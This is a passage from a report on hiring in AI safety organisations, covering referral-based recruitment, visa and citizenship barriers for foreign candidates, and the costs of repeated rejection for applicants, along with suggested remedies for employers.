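There is no reliable figure for the share of AI safety jobs that employers fill without advertising. Figures for the wider economy cover jobs filled through networks or referrals, including those the employer may also have advertised. *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that people find 25% to 40% of European jobs and about half of American jobs through networks. Pieper et al. cite older estimates that organisations fill 30% to 50% of their openings through referrals.

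The AI safety figures have the same problem. Applicants from the 80,000 Hours job board made up about 21% of top candidates at 45 organisations, but the rest could have come from an employer's own website, LinkedIn or another job board. A person missing from the headhunters' database may also have answered an advertisement. To measure closed rounds, employers would have to record whether they advertised each position they filled.

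### What research on referrals has found

*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill and colleagues, 2015) uses personnel records from nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were about as productive as other workers on most measures, but referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. Pieper et al. report that employers made 21% to 39% more profit from referred workers than from others.

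These comparisons can't show what happens when an employer starts encouraging referrals. Friebel and colleagues tested this in a 13-month experiment with more than 10,000 workers at a European grocery chain. They randomly assigned its 238 stores to five groups. One had no referral programme, one only invited workers to refer people, and three also paid bonuses of different sizes. The largest bonus was 40% of a month's after-tax pay, and workers got it only if they and the person they referred both stayed at least five months.

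| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Referrals as a share of hires, largest bonus | 5% |
| Referrals without a bonus | None |
| Attrition among referred workers, compared with similar workers | 45% lower |
| Staff turnover in stores with a programme | About 15% lower |
| Labour costs | Up to 2.8% lower |

The 15% is the stronger finding because stores were assigned a programme at random, whereas the 45% comes from comparing people who may have differed in other ways. About 95% of the savings came from non-referred workers staying longer, which happened even in stores where nobody made a referral. Surveys suggested that these workers liked having a say in hiring. Employers can give staff that say and still advertise every job, so this result doesn't support closed rounds.

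Larger bonuses brought more referrals, but the people referred were less likely to stay. Coefficient Giving's $5,000 reward, about 59% of a month's pre-tax base salary for one of its remote recruiters in the US, may bring in more poor candidates without leading to more poor hires. Coefficient's work tests can screen out weak candidates, whereas the grocery chain hired 97% of referred applicants.

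Evidence from universities is closer to AI safety research. In *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) studied Spanish promotion exams in which a lottery assigned evaluators to committees, so chance decided which candidates faced someone they knew. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in research output. A weaker connection, such as an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped a quarter as much.

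Candidates promoted with the help of a weak connection later did more research than others who were promoted. Those promoted with the help of a strong connection had worse records before and after promotion, as Zinovyeva and Bagues also reported in the earlier version of their paper. Weak connections seem to have given evaluators useful information, while favouritism outweighed the information from strong ones.

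AI safety employers most value endorsements from close collaborators, who are also the most likely to be biased. A mentor who only gives a reference has less power than the Spanish evaluators, who could vote on candidates. The risk of bias is greatest when a mentor hires their own former fellow.

*Promotion through Connections* (2017) describes a way to tell whether evaluators favour their contacts or just know more about them, without waiting years to see who succeeds. If evaluators know something about their contacts that isn't on the CV, their decisions about those contacts will look more random to someone who sees only the CV. Pure favouritism would instead make contacts more likely to be promoted however strong or weak their CVs are. A single nonprofit hires too few people to use this method, but a large fellowship might be able to.

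#### Inequality

Referrals can also produce unequal results among equally good people. Suppose 50 candidates have contacts in the field and 50 don't, and there are ten jobs. Five go to people with contacts through closed rounds, and the other five go at random to anyone still looking. People with contacts get about 7.4 of the jobs on average, so each has about a 15% chance of being hired, compared with about 5% for the others. Those hired then recommend people they know for the next ten jobs, so the gap can last. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020) covers this kind of immobility, along with inequality and inefficiency.

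### The case for and against hiring through networks

Referrals let an employer use a standard that is hard to describe in an advertisement. Ben West, a hiring manager who commented on Marais's article, wanted highly skilled generalists but found that every wording had drawbacks. "Senior" might put off talented young people, and asking applicants to judge their own skill mostly tests their confidence. He could ask people he knew well to apply the standard, but he admitted that this kept him from hiring outside his circle.

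Another commenter, Mark Aiken, compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organisations. This is a serious objection because people in the field want it to grow.

#### Screening for familiarity

Outsiders who are considered may still fail questions that ask about values but really test familiarity with the community, including its vocabulary. In the 2026 interviews, one person who matches candidates with employers had to screen for "taste" and a unique online presence, but nobody had defined either. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered.

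Employers have reasons to ask about commitment. A commenter on Marais's article distinguished context (knowledge of the field) from alignment (belief in its aims). Years in the community may be a sign that someone won't leave for a better-paid job. Some people also worry that research fellowships train people who go on to make AI more capable. The commenter saw little risk of this with a web designer or an HR manager, and thought employers demanded far too much proof from them.

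Attendance at AI safety events is a poor measure of whether a candidate cares about AI risk or understands the field. A person can learn the vocabulary without caring about the risk, and an experienced official who cares a great deal may never have heard of the conferences. An employer could instead give candidates some reading and ask them to apply it to a decision they would face in the job.

#### Places, interests and opinions

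Networks favour people who live near the employers. MATS and METR are in Berkeley, GovAI and UK AISI have offices in London, and 80,000 Hours prefers to base its headhunters in London, the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington. Someone in Nairobi can take an online course but will rarely meet these organisations' staff by chance, and moving closer may require a visa. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes how a fellowship brought its author to the Bay Area and helped her build connections there. One reader replied that the few programmes open to applicants worldwide were for technical people.

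Endorsements can also involve conflicts of interest. A mentor looks more successful when former fellows get good jobs. When Coefficient's recruiters ask a nonprofit director for names, the director may feel unable to refuse, even if the best candidate is on their own staff, because they depend on Coefficient for money.

People who recommend candidates whose judgement they trust may also favour candidates who agree with them, which can leave mistaken beliefs about outsiders unchallenged. Public health workers often have to act quickly with little information, yet several people told one public health professional, who had spent most of a 20-year career in government, that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. A team with no former officials is less likely to notice this mistake.

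### Possible remedies

Employers can advertise a job and still use their networks. GovAI's 2025 advertisement for a *Hiring Specialist*, for example, described a role that included both running hiring rounds and headhunting. In the fairest version, everyone takes the same tests, including people a recruiter approached, so a referral guarantees careful consideration but not a passing result. Closed hiring rounds are easier to defend for short, urgent contracts than for permanent jobs, where a few weeks' delay matters less.

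Blind marking, which Epoch AI already uses, prevents a familiar name from raising a score. It works best if the employer finalises the test scores before asking for references. But in a small field, a marker may still recognise a candidate from the research they describe, and interviews can't be anonymous. Blind marking also doesn't help people who never heard about the job.

Shared candidate pools could make more use of good candidates who narrowly miss a place. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that organisations exchange these candidates' applications, with their permission, or invite them straight to another programme's interviews. The Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government scheme, went further by giving graduates from any field a single national assessment, and every federal agency recognised a pass. AI safety has no single employer, so organisations would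 first have to agree on what to test. They should also keep accepting direct applications, because otherwise one mistaken rejection could shut someone out of the field.

Some of the people MATS Research interviewed wanted every fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors aren't well known, but separate scores may add little if mentors give fellows they like high marks for everything. Employers would learn more if mentors compared each fellow with previous ones, and if employers could see how a mentor's earlier favourites had performed.

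None of these evaluations would help someone who can't get into a fellowship. Aiken proposed short paid projects, such as writing a communications strategy or improving an organisation's hiring process. The employer gets finished work even if it doesn't hire the person, and the outsider gets a reference from someone in the field. Employers would have to advertise these projects too, or the work would go to people they already know.

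## Visas, citizenship rules and relocation

A candidate from abroad may be unable or unwilling to take a job even if the employer wants to hire them. Some people lack permission to work in the employer's country. Others have permission but aren't eligible for a particular government post. For example, an Indian citizen with a US green card can work at any American lab but normally can't join the federal civil service. A third group could legally take the job but won't move, perhaps because of a partner's career or a sick parent. Better visa rules help only the first group, and remote work helps mainly the first and third.

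### Routes into the United States

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers. The job must require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific subject, and the employer has to apply. The US allows 65,000 new H-1B workers a year, plus 20,000 with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Some employers are exempt from this limit, known as the cap.

Employers subject to the cap enter their candidates in a lottery each March. Since 27 February 2026 the lottery has favoured higher pay, under the Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025). The government sorts salaries into four levels for each occupation and area. A candidate at the lowest level gets one entry, and a candidate at the highest gets four. Four entries don't quadruple someone's chance, because nobody can win twice:

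chance with k entries = 1 − (1 − chance with one entry)^k

If one entry gave a 20% chance (an invented figure), two would give 36%, three 49% and four 59%.

Employers submitted 211,600 registrations for the first weighted H-1B lottery, 38.5% fewer than the year before, according to Business Standard's *H-1B registrations down; more approvals for higher degrees, salaries*. There were about 40 places for every 100 registrations. Only 17.7% of the winning registrations were at the lowest pay level, and 71.5% were for people with an American master's degree or doctorate.

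In 2026, registration for the H-1B lottery ran from 4 to 19 March, and employers could file full petitions from 1 April to 30 June (EB5 Insights, 2026). The visas count towards the fiscal year that starts on 1 October, so a lottery winner usually waits more than six months to begin work. *H-1B FY2027* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported in July that the government had filled all 85,000 places and would hold no second draw, so anyone who lost in March has to wait for the next lottery.

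Pay may matter more in 2027. A rule in final review in November 2026 would raise the pay benchmarks for all four levels, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes*. The version proposed in March would raise the lowest benchmark from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay for the occupation, and the third from the 50th to the 70th. A salary at the 60th percentile would then earn two lottery entries instead of three. An employer offering a beginner a salary at the 25th percentile would have to raise the offer to sponsor that person.

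#### Employers exempt from the cap

Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, and nonprofit or government research organisations don't need the H-1B lottery and can apply at any time of year, according to the law firm Duane Morris. For a nonprofit to qualify as a research organisation, research must be a "fundamental activity" but needn't be its primary mission, according to The National Law Review. METR fits this description well. An organisation that mainly runs courses or campaigns has a weaker case, unless it is affiliated with a university. Frontier labs are companies, so they have to use the lottery.

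The exemption can make it harder for workers to move later to an employer that is subject to the cap. People who have already been counted towards the cap can usually change jobs without entering the lottery again, but someone whose first H-1B job is at an exempt nonprofit has not been counted. A researcher on an H-1B can therefore move from Anthropic to METR quite easily, but one who started at METR may have to win the lottery to move to Anthropic.

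#### Other American visas

| Route | Who can use it | AI safety employers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| O-1 | People with a record of extraordinary ability | Any that will prepare a detailed petition |
| J-1 | Researchers, trainees and others on approved exchange programmes | Mainly universities, and organisations working with an approved sponsor |
| Student work permission | Foreign students and recent graduates of American universities | Most, if the work relates to the degree |

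The O-1 has no cap or lottery. Scientists normally qualify by meeting at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, judging other people's work, high pay and original contributions of major significance. Two papers may satisfy the criterion for articles, but the researcher needs evidence for at least two other criteria. Reviewing for a conference could help with the judging criterion, and a frontier lab's salary with the one for high pay. Collecting the evidence and letters can take months, so the O-1 suits established researchers better than people leaving their first fellowship.

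A J-1 visa lasts as long as the approved programme it covers. Some holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, so a researcher who hopes to stay in the US should find out whether this rule applies to them before accepting a J-1.

Foreign students on an F-1 visa can use optional practical training (OPT) to work for a year after their degree. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can usually add two more years if their employer meets extra conditions. Over those three years, a graduate could enter up to three H-1B lotteries while already doing the job. On 14 September 2026, a court blocked a new rule that would have limited many F-1 and J-1 stays to four years at a time, which is shorter than many doctorates (Pabian Law, 2026).

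### The $100,000 payment

Ordinary H-1B fees are about $2,000 to $5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Second judge blocks Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B worker visas* (2026). In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad. At a nonprofit where each employee costs $180,000 a year, as in the earlier budget example, $100,000 would pay for more than six months of another person's work.

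Employers did not have to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in late 2026. A judge first ruled against the fee in June, in a case brought by 20 states, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). A California judge also blocked it on 30 September, after Trump had extended it to 21 September 2027. The government has appealed both rulings. It intends to collect the fee if it wins, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*.

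By late October the US government had begun to approve H-1B petitions filed without the $100,000 fee, but some had been pending for longer than the 15 business days promised to employers who pay for faster processing (Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*). Employers planning a hire therefore have to allow for both a delay and a possible fee.

The government also wants a separate permanent fee of $103,265, set out in the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). Public comments closed on 24 September, and the fee was not in force in November. The two charges would affect different employers. Leaving aside individual exceptions, this is who would pay if the government won its appeals and also adopted the new fee:

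| Hire | $100,000 payment | $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt nonprofit hires someone living abroad | Yes | No |
| Lab hires someone living abroad through the lottery | Yes | Yes |
| Lab hires a foreign graduate already in the US through the lottery | No | Yes |

In the middle case, the lab would pay $203,265 on top of the usual fees. A company offering $445,000 for a safety researcher might pay that for an exceptional candidate, but few employers would for a beginner. As Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* points out, the first charge already gave companies a reason to prefer foreign students at American universities over candidates abroad. The second would apply equally to both groups, so the students would keep that advantage but would also become expensive to hire.

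### The UK, the EU and Canada

Britain's Skilled Worker visa has no lottery. The employer needs a sponsor licence, and the salary must reach both a general minimum and the going rate for the occupation. The Home Office raised the general minimum to £41,700 in July 2025. GovAI's hiring associate job in London pays at least £74,000, so the general minimum is unlikely to block many full-time AI safety jobs there. It could block a low-paid traineeship.

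Two other routes don't depend on a particular employer. The Global Talent visa is for people whom an approved body recognises as leaders or potential leaders in fields such as science and digital technology. The High Potential Individual visa is for recent graduates of highly ranked universities outside the UK, and normally lasts two years, or three for people with a doctorate. Someone with a qualifying degree can move to London before finding a job. But the list of universities is based on international rankings, so the visa mostly helps people who studied in rich countries.

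The EU's Blue Card scheme covers graduates with a sufficiently well-paid job offer, but each participating country issues its own permits and sets its own salary minimum. Many countries also have permits for researchers. Canada launched a stream for specialised technology workers in 2017, with a target of processing applications in two weeks. An AI safety organisation can use the stream only if it has a Canadian office or can arrange for a local company to employ the person.

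### Citizenship and clearance

A work visa alone doesn't make someone eligible for a government job. UK AISI's non-technical jobs follow the civil service nationality rules, so they are generally open only to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans with rights under the Brexit agreements. An Indian with permission to work in Britain could join AISI's operations team, but an American with the same visa normally couldn't.

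Security vetting is a separate obstacle. AISI's vetted roles usually require two years of UK residence. A newcomer could take an unvetted job in London first and apply again later.

CAISI's successor, CAISSI, is part of a federal agency, and a 1976 executive order generally reserves competitive federal civil service jobs for American citizens and nationals. Agencies can make limited exceptions, but a foreign researcher can't count on getting one. The EU AI Office normally hires only citizens of EU member states, though the Commission can make exceptions for some temporary and contract staff. This requirement helps explain why employers told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that European citizens who understood AI were hard to find.

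Policy jobs outside government can be nearly as restrictive. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people working on American policy usually need to spend much of their time in Washington, and those working on EU policy in Brussels. Some government posts also require a law or policy degree.

### One researcher with three offers

Suppose a researcher in Bangalore has an Indian master's degree in computer science and two published papers. On 1 December 2026 she receives offers from a Berkeley research nonprofit, a frontier lab in San Francisco and an AI safety institute in London. The timings below are estimates that assume the 2027 American lottery follows the 2026 calendar.

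| Offer | Route | Main costs | Likely start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley nonprofit, exempt from the cap | H-1B, filed at once | $2,000–$5,000 in fees; $100,000 more if the courts allow it | February to April 2027 |
| San Francisco lab | H-1B lottery in March 2027 | $215 to register, then $2,000–$5,000; possibly $203,265 more | October 2027, if she wins |
| London institute | Skilled Worker visa | Visa fee and health surcharge, plus the employer's charges | January to March 2027 |

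The nonprofit's exemption would save her at least six months compared with the lab. She should ask the nonprofit whether the government has already approved an exempt H-1B for another of its employees, because the first such petition is riskier. She would also need a visa appointment at an American consulate, which can take longer than the petition. If the nonprofit isn't exempt, she would enter the same lottery as the lab's candidates, probably with fewer entries because the nonprofit pays less.

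The lab's high salary would probably give her four lottery entries. With the invented 59% chance of winning used above, she would have a 41% chance of losing and waiting for the 2028 lottery. If she won that one, she could start in October 2028, 22 months after the offer. Her Indian degree doesn't qualify her for the extra 20,000 places. The lab could try an O-1, but two papers alone aren't enough. If it has a London office, employing her there would be faster.

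The London offer is the safest if the role doesn't need vetting. The Home Office set the health surcharge at £1,035 a year in 2024. At that rate, she would have to pay £3,105 up front for three years unless the employer covers it. If the role does need vetting, she may not be eligible, even if she can get a visa quickly.

If she had a master's degree from an American university and unused OPT, she could start at the lab within weeks, enter the lottery while working, and compete for the extra 20,000 places.

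### Work trials for visitors

Work trials can cause visa problems before a candidate has an offer. Visitors to the US and UK can attend job interviews but generally can't work for a local employer. A two-day trial in Berkeley or two weeks of project work may count as employment, and not paying the candidate doesn't necessarily make it legal.

The safest alternative is a remote trial from a country where the candidate can already work. A remote trial is harder to judge fairly if other candidates visit the office, as the Effective Altruism Foundation found with its one remote candidate in 2018. An employer that expects foreign finalists could run the whole trial online for all candidates.

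### How employers respond

Large labs that sponsor visas, such as Anthropic, can spread the cost of immigration lawyers over many hires, and several labs have offices in London as well as California. A small nonprofit may sponsor one person every few years and has to learn the rules each time. Pabian Law expects recent layoffs to bring closer scrutiny of an employer's H-1B applications, which is a risk for a nonprofit that might have to cut staff when a grant ends.

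Remote work avoids the need for a visa but can still raise legal problems. An organisation without an office in India can hire a researcher there as an independent contractor, though a full-time contractor with one client may legally count as an employee. It can also pay an employer of record, a local company that formally employs the researcher and handles tax and benefits. Kessie (2026), in *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume*, mentions both as options while an H-1B petition is pending.

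Both work better for writing, data analysis or experiments on public models than for work on a lab's internal systems. A lab that worries about theft may not want to give someone abroad access to model weights. A new researcher in Bangalore would also get little live help from a supervisor in Berkeley, because Bangalore is at least 12 and a half hours ahead of California. It is only about five hours ahead of London, which leaves half a working day in common.

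Critics say these practices shut out people from most of the world. One reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that people who talk about "talent" usually mean talent in the US and Europe, where most jobs and fellowships are. Another complained that employers favour degrees from Western institutions. People who can't get a visa even to visit London or Berkeley also miss chances to earn referrals.

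Visa restrictions and costs don't justify rejecting every foreign applicant. Employers can't change the lottery or civil service nationality rules, and a nonprofit with eight staff has good reason to avoid a hire that might cost an extra $100,000. But these reasons don't apply to applicants who already have permission to work, and they apply much less to those who could do the job from home. Employers can't identify either group from nationality alone, so they need to ask whether applicants can already work in the country, for how long, and whether they would accept a remote job.

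Employers could also state their visa limits in the job advertisement. METR's statement that it can probably sponsor a cap-exempt H-1B visa is more useful to a foreign applicant than a promise to welcome candidates from everywhere. If an employer can't sponsor anyone, saying so would save some applicants hours of unpaid tests for a job they can't legally take.

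## What repeated rejection does to applicants

Most applicants with permission to work still won't get the job, and many will be rejected repeatedly. This takes time and money, lowers their confidence, changes how well they think they fit the work, and leads some to leave the field. These effects don't always occur together. An applicant with savings may lose little besides confidence, and one who correctly concludes that research doesn't suit them may be better off.

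Much of what we know about AI safety applicants comes from forum posts and interviews, which overrepresent people with something to report. People who get a job on their second attempt have little reason to write about it, and those who give up may not want to.

### Lost time and money

In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous applicant described making 20 applications in 12 months to organisations connected with effective altruism, without getting an offer. The listed hours add up to 298, or about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. Two work trials, a grant proposal and one programme's tests took 154 of those hours. The applicant guessed that the total would roughly double if it included time spent finding vacancies and researching visas. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything.

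A commenter on the same post logged about 101 hours on seven applications in 2018 and got three offers. One was from an Oxford research programme that had rejected the post's author after 50 hours of work on the application. The commenter also flew from Germany to San Francisco for a conference, spending between 10% and 50% of their available savings.

More recent accounts are similar. A recruiter at a charity incubator wrote in 2025 that they had applied to 16 organisations and spent more than 100 hours on applications to get the job, even though they had already held four part-time roles in the effective altruism movement. The web designer Marais volunteered for six months and treated paid work "like a side project" during that time.

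### Confidence and mental health

The applicant who wrote the 2019 post had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. After hearing that the movement badly needed people, the applicant took the rejections to mean that it needed *capable* people. The applicant might still have applied for the same jobs knowing how competitive they were, but with lower expectations and less shame.

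*Rejected from all the "EA" Jobs you applied for?* (2025) makes a similar point about people used to succeeding at university and at work, some of whom then lose faith in the movement. One commenter objected that this leaves out people who have never been high achievers, who may conclude that they have no hope at all. In *Rejection thread*, someone who had received about 100 rejections after college thought they hurt more when something besides the job was at stake. That is common in AI safety, where a job may also seem like the only way to help with an urgent problem.

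Larger studies cover unemployment and job search in general. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 cross-sectional and 87 longitudinal studies. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51), which means a randomly chosen unemployed person would be more distressed than a randomly chosen employed person about 64% of the time. Among the unemployed, 34% had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The longitudinal studies supported the view that unemployment causes distress. Distress also made people more likely to lose jobs or fail to find them, but this effect was weak.

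Krueger and Mueller (2011) interviewed 6,025 unemployed American workers every week for up to 24 weeks. The workers became unhappier the longer they were out of work, and they were particularly sad while looking for a job. They also spent less and less time looking.

Neither study separates the effects of rejection from the other effects of unemployment, such as losing income, routine and colleagues. Many AI safety applicants are students or already have jobs. The findings apply most directly to people who quit a job to change fields, as at least three of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 had done. The effect is probably smaller for people applying from a secure job.

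### How many applications an offer takes

If every application has the same chance of success and the results are independent, the chance of getting at least one offer follows the same formula as the chance of winning the H-1B lottery with several entries:

| Chance per application | Applications for an even chance of an offer | Chance of no offer after 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 69 | 82% |
| 2% | About 34 | 67% |
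| 5% | About 14 | 36% |

Twenty failures are therefore the most likely result of 20 applications if each has a 1% or 2% chance of success, and not unusual if each has a 5% chance. At 15 hours each, the average in the 2019 post, 14 applications would take about five weeks of full-time work and 69 would take half a year. The half-year estimate is probably too high, because low-chance applications usually end early.

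Real applications aren't independent, because the same confusing CV or missing skill can put off every employer. Applicants also differ in their chances. If half of them have a 9% chance per application and the other half 1%, the average is still 5%, but only 43% will have an offer after 14 applications, compared with 51% if everyone had a 5% chance. Those still without an offer will mostly be people with the 1% chance, so the average chance among them falls with every round.

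### What ten rejections should teach an applicant

An applicant can use Bayes' rule, which updates a belief in proportion to how well each possibility predicted the evidence. In this invented example, she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong or a weak fit for research jobs:

- A strong fit reaches the final stage 40% of the time and gets 25% of those jobs, a 10% chance per application.
- A weak fit reaches the final stage 10% of the time and gets 10% of those jobs, a 1% chance per application.

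She then gets ten rejections. A strong fit would have a 35% chance of ten failures (0.9^10) and a weak fit a 90% chance (0.99^10). Her probability of being a strong fit falls from 50% to:

0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.90) = 28%

But she also knows how far she got each time, and that matters much more than the number of rejections:

| Final stages reached in ten rejections | Probability that she is a strong fit | Chance of an offer from the next application |
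|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1.2% |
| One | 8% | 1.7% |
| Two | 30% | 3.7% |
| Three | 68% | 7.2% |

If she reached three final stages, ten rejections should make her more confident that she is a strong fit than when she started. If she reached none, she should be much less confident, unless the rejections had a common cause. If all ten employers turned her down at the first screen because of the same badly written CV, she has learned about as much as from one rejection, and her probability of being a strong fit would be 40% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9)), not 2%. The sensible response is to have someone check the CV before concluding anything about her ability.

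The applicant who wrote the 2019 post reached what looked like the final stage at least five times. Three of the 20 applications ended because the applicant withdrew, one because the employer hired nobody, and one without any reply, so at most 15 were actual rejections. This record suggests that employers took the applicant seriously. The rejections may reflect bad luck and noise in selection, but they may also reflect a weakness that shows only in late stages. A recruitment director has described applicants who keep passing the early stages and then fail everywhere for the same reason, such as defensiveness in interviews; more applications of the same kind won't help them.

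Ávila's experience, described in *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024), is a warning against reading too much into early failures. Ávila, also a pseudonym, had 18 rejections by April 2024, mostly in the first round. By June, the applicant had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

*Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* claims that 30 rejections are very weak evidence about someone's ability to do good. That is right, because most useful jobs are at other kinds of employer. But 30 rejections without reaching a final stage are strong evidence that something about those applications needs to change.

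### Leaving the field

In *An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026), Alex Chalk, a former software developer in Canada with a philosophy degree from Oxford, describes retraining for AI policy. Chalk took a master's degree with scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and completed a government internship. Chalk then applied to every government job that sounded related to technology policy and to every hiring organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report. None of the applications led to an interview. A year after the internship, Chalk had reached "a personal breaking point" and stopped.

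Researchers and officials had told Chalk, "wow, you sound super-qualified", but they weren't the people deciding whom to interview. Chalk blamed a shortage of jobs in Canada, a lack of direct policy experience, and having assumed that employers would create positions to meet an obvious need. Chalk didn't expect to regret the attempt, which had brought back the feeling of being good at something.

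Seven of the 18 professionals interviewed in 2026 reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Because of how the researchers found participants, this 39% isn't a reliable estimate of how many experienced applicants leave, and some people who stop applying stay in the field. Five of the 18 had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, and three more were considering it.

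Nobody seems to know how many rejected applicants leave the field. A summary published alongside *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports that an audit of 17 AI safety talent programmes found none that had published any follow-up of rejected applicants. Programmes could find out cheaply by sending rejected applicants a short survey a year later, though those who had left would be the least likely to answer.

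Leaving isn't always permanent. After several effective altruism organisations turned him down, one researcher retrained in data science, worked as an AI consultant for three years, and then met his future employer at a conference. His story was chosen for a post to encourage people, so it is little evidence of how often this works. Changing careers is also harder for people in mid-career. A commenter with nine years' experience pointed out that someone who has spent a career fundraising for charities can't easily switch to a well-paid corporate job and donate instead.

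### Applying widely or selectively

*Don't think, just apply! (usually)* advises people to consider only whether the next stage is worth their time, and to decide whether they want the job once they have an offer. It suggests about 20 applications a year for people looking for work and about five for everyone else. If each application has a 5% chance of success, 20 applications give a 64% chance of at least one offer, but if each has a 1% chance, that falls to 18%.

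A commenter on the 2025 post offered a way to test this advice. Suppose an offer is worth $20,000 to the applicant, an hour of their time is worth $20, and the chance of an offer is 1%. The application is then worth $200. An hour-long first stage costs $20, and the full 40-hour process would cost $800 (the comment gives $400 by mistake).

Most applicants never reach the later stages, so the average cost of applying is much lower than $800. If one in five gets past the first hour, the average is $176 ($20 + 0.2 × 39 × $20), and applying is just worthwhile. Those who get through have a 5% chance, worth $1,000, for at most another $780 of their time. If the first stage took ten hours instead of one, the average cost would be $320 and applying would not be worthwhile.

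"Just apply" is therefore good advice when the first stage is short and the applicant doesn't know their own chances. It most helps people who underestimate themselves. In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, an 80,000 Hours staff member opposed telling unsure candidates not to apply, because women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out of jobs they could do well. The job seeker who started the discussion replied that people may be the best judges of their own fit. This argument is more convincing for someone who has applied for ten similar jobs than for someone who has applied for none.

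Applying early can also help people find out whether they like the work. The person with about 100 rejections found an Open Philanthropy work trial useful because they learned that they didn't enjoy that kind of work.

Applying selectively makes more sense when each application takes many hours, when savings are running out, or when similar employers have already rejected the applicant at the same stage. An applicant with 60 hours could send 30 two-hour applications with a 1% chance each, or six ten-hour applications with a 5% chance each, and would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer either way. Spending five times as long on each application is therefore worthwhile only if it makes success more than five times as likely. Careful wording rarely improves the odds that much, but choosing jobs that fit much better might.

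Some applicants should stop applying for a while and build a record of relevant work. A commenter on *Struggling to transition into an EA-aligned job* argued that employers strongly favour people who have one, and advised newcomers to build it on their own initiative. Chalk, whose applications never led to an interview, might have gained more from a small policy project with a named partner than from another 20 applications. But unpaid projects take time too, and people who need an income can't do many of them.

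### What employers and advisers can do

#### Honest odds

Ávila asked employers to publish statistics on past applicants and to say plainly which qualifications and citizenship they require. Some already give rough odds. One employer told internship applicants it could take 20 out of 600, or about 3%.

But statistics about successful candidates can mislead. In the comments on Ávila's post, one person warned that saying "more than half of those we hired had PhDs" might discourage good applicants even if the employer gave PhDs no weight. Another suggested comparing success rates instead. If 10% of applicants with a PhD get the job and 1% of the others do, having a PhD strongly predicts success. If the rate is 2% for both groups, a PhD doesn't predict success, although most of those hired may still have one because most applicants did. Employers should therefore publish the success rate for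 each group, preferably among applicants who meet the stated requirements.

#### Reasons for rejection

A specific reason for a rejection can save an applicant years. A commenter on *Thank you for your time* asked a charity incubator why it had rejected them, and was told they hadn't shown enough creativity in the final interview to found a charity. The commenter gave up on founding one, felt relieved, and thinks they found a job sooner as a result. Ávila wanted just one sentence of explanation, "even if it's hurtful".

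#### Referral of near-misses

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Many of these organisations send everyone the same letter, whether they narrowly missed a place, need more training, or applied to the wrong kind of programme. Nearly half of the letters recommend BlueDot's courses, which is frustrating advice for people who have already taken them. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists that employers can use.

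*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write recommendation letters for strong candidates they turn down, to reduce the reviewing other programmes have to do. The letters would take time to write and make programmes' decisions less independent, and a programme might not trust another's judgement. Ávila was willing to let employers share a CV for up to a year but not test results, because one bad day could then count against an applicant everywhere. Sharing only positive recommendations would largely avoid that problem.

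Some programmes can avoid creating near-misses. In *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback* (2023), Linda Linsefors described accepting the first 20 applicants who met the minimum standard for one event, and advertising another less widely so that nobody would miss out for lack of room. These methods would suit an introductory course better than a senior job, because they give up the chance to choose the best applicants.

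#### Stopping points agreed in advance

Before the first rejection, advisers can help applicants decide when to reconsider their plan. For example, an applicant might agree to review it after ten applications, 150 hours or spending three months of savings, whichever comes first. If they had reached several final stages, they would continue and ask those employers why they were rejected. If they had reached none, they would ask someone to check their application, try a different kind of job, or return to paid work elsewhere while building a track record.

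The limit has to suit the person. Someone with a secure job can keep applying occasionally for years, while someone supporting a family may need to stop after a few months, even with a good chance of eventual success. Advisers whose organisations want more people in the field should be especially careful to set the limit early, because they have a reason to recommend one more attempt.

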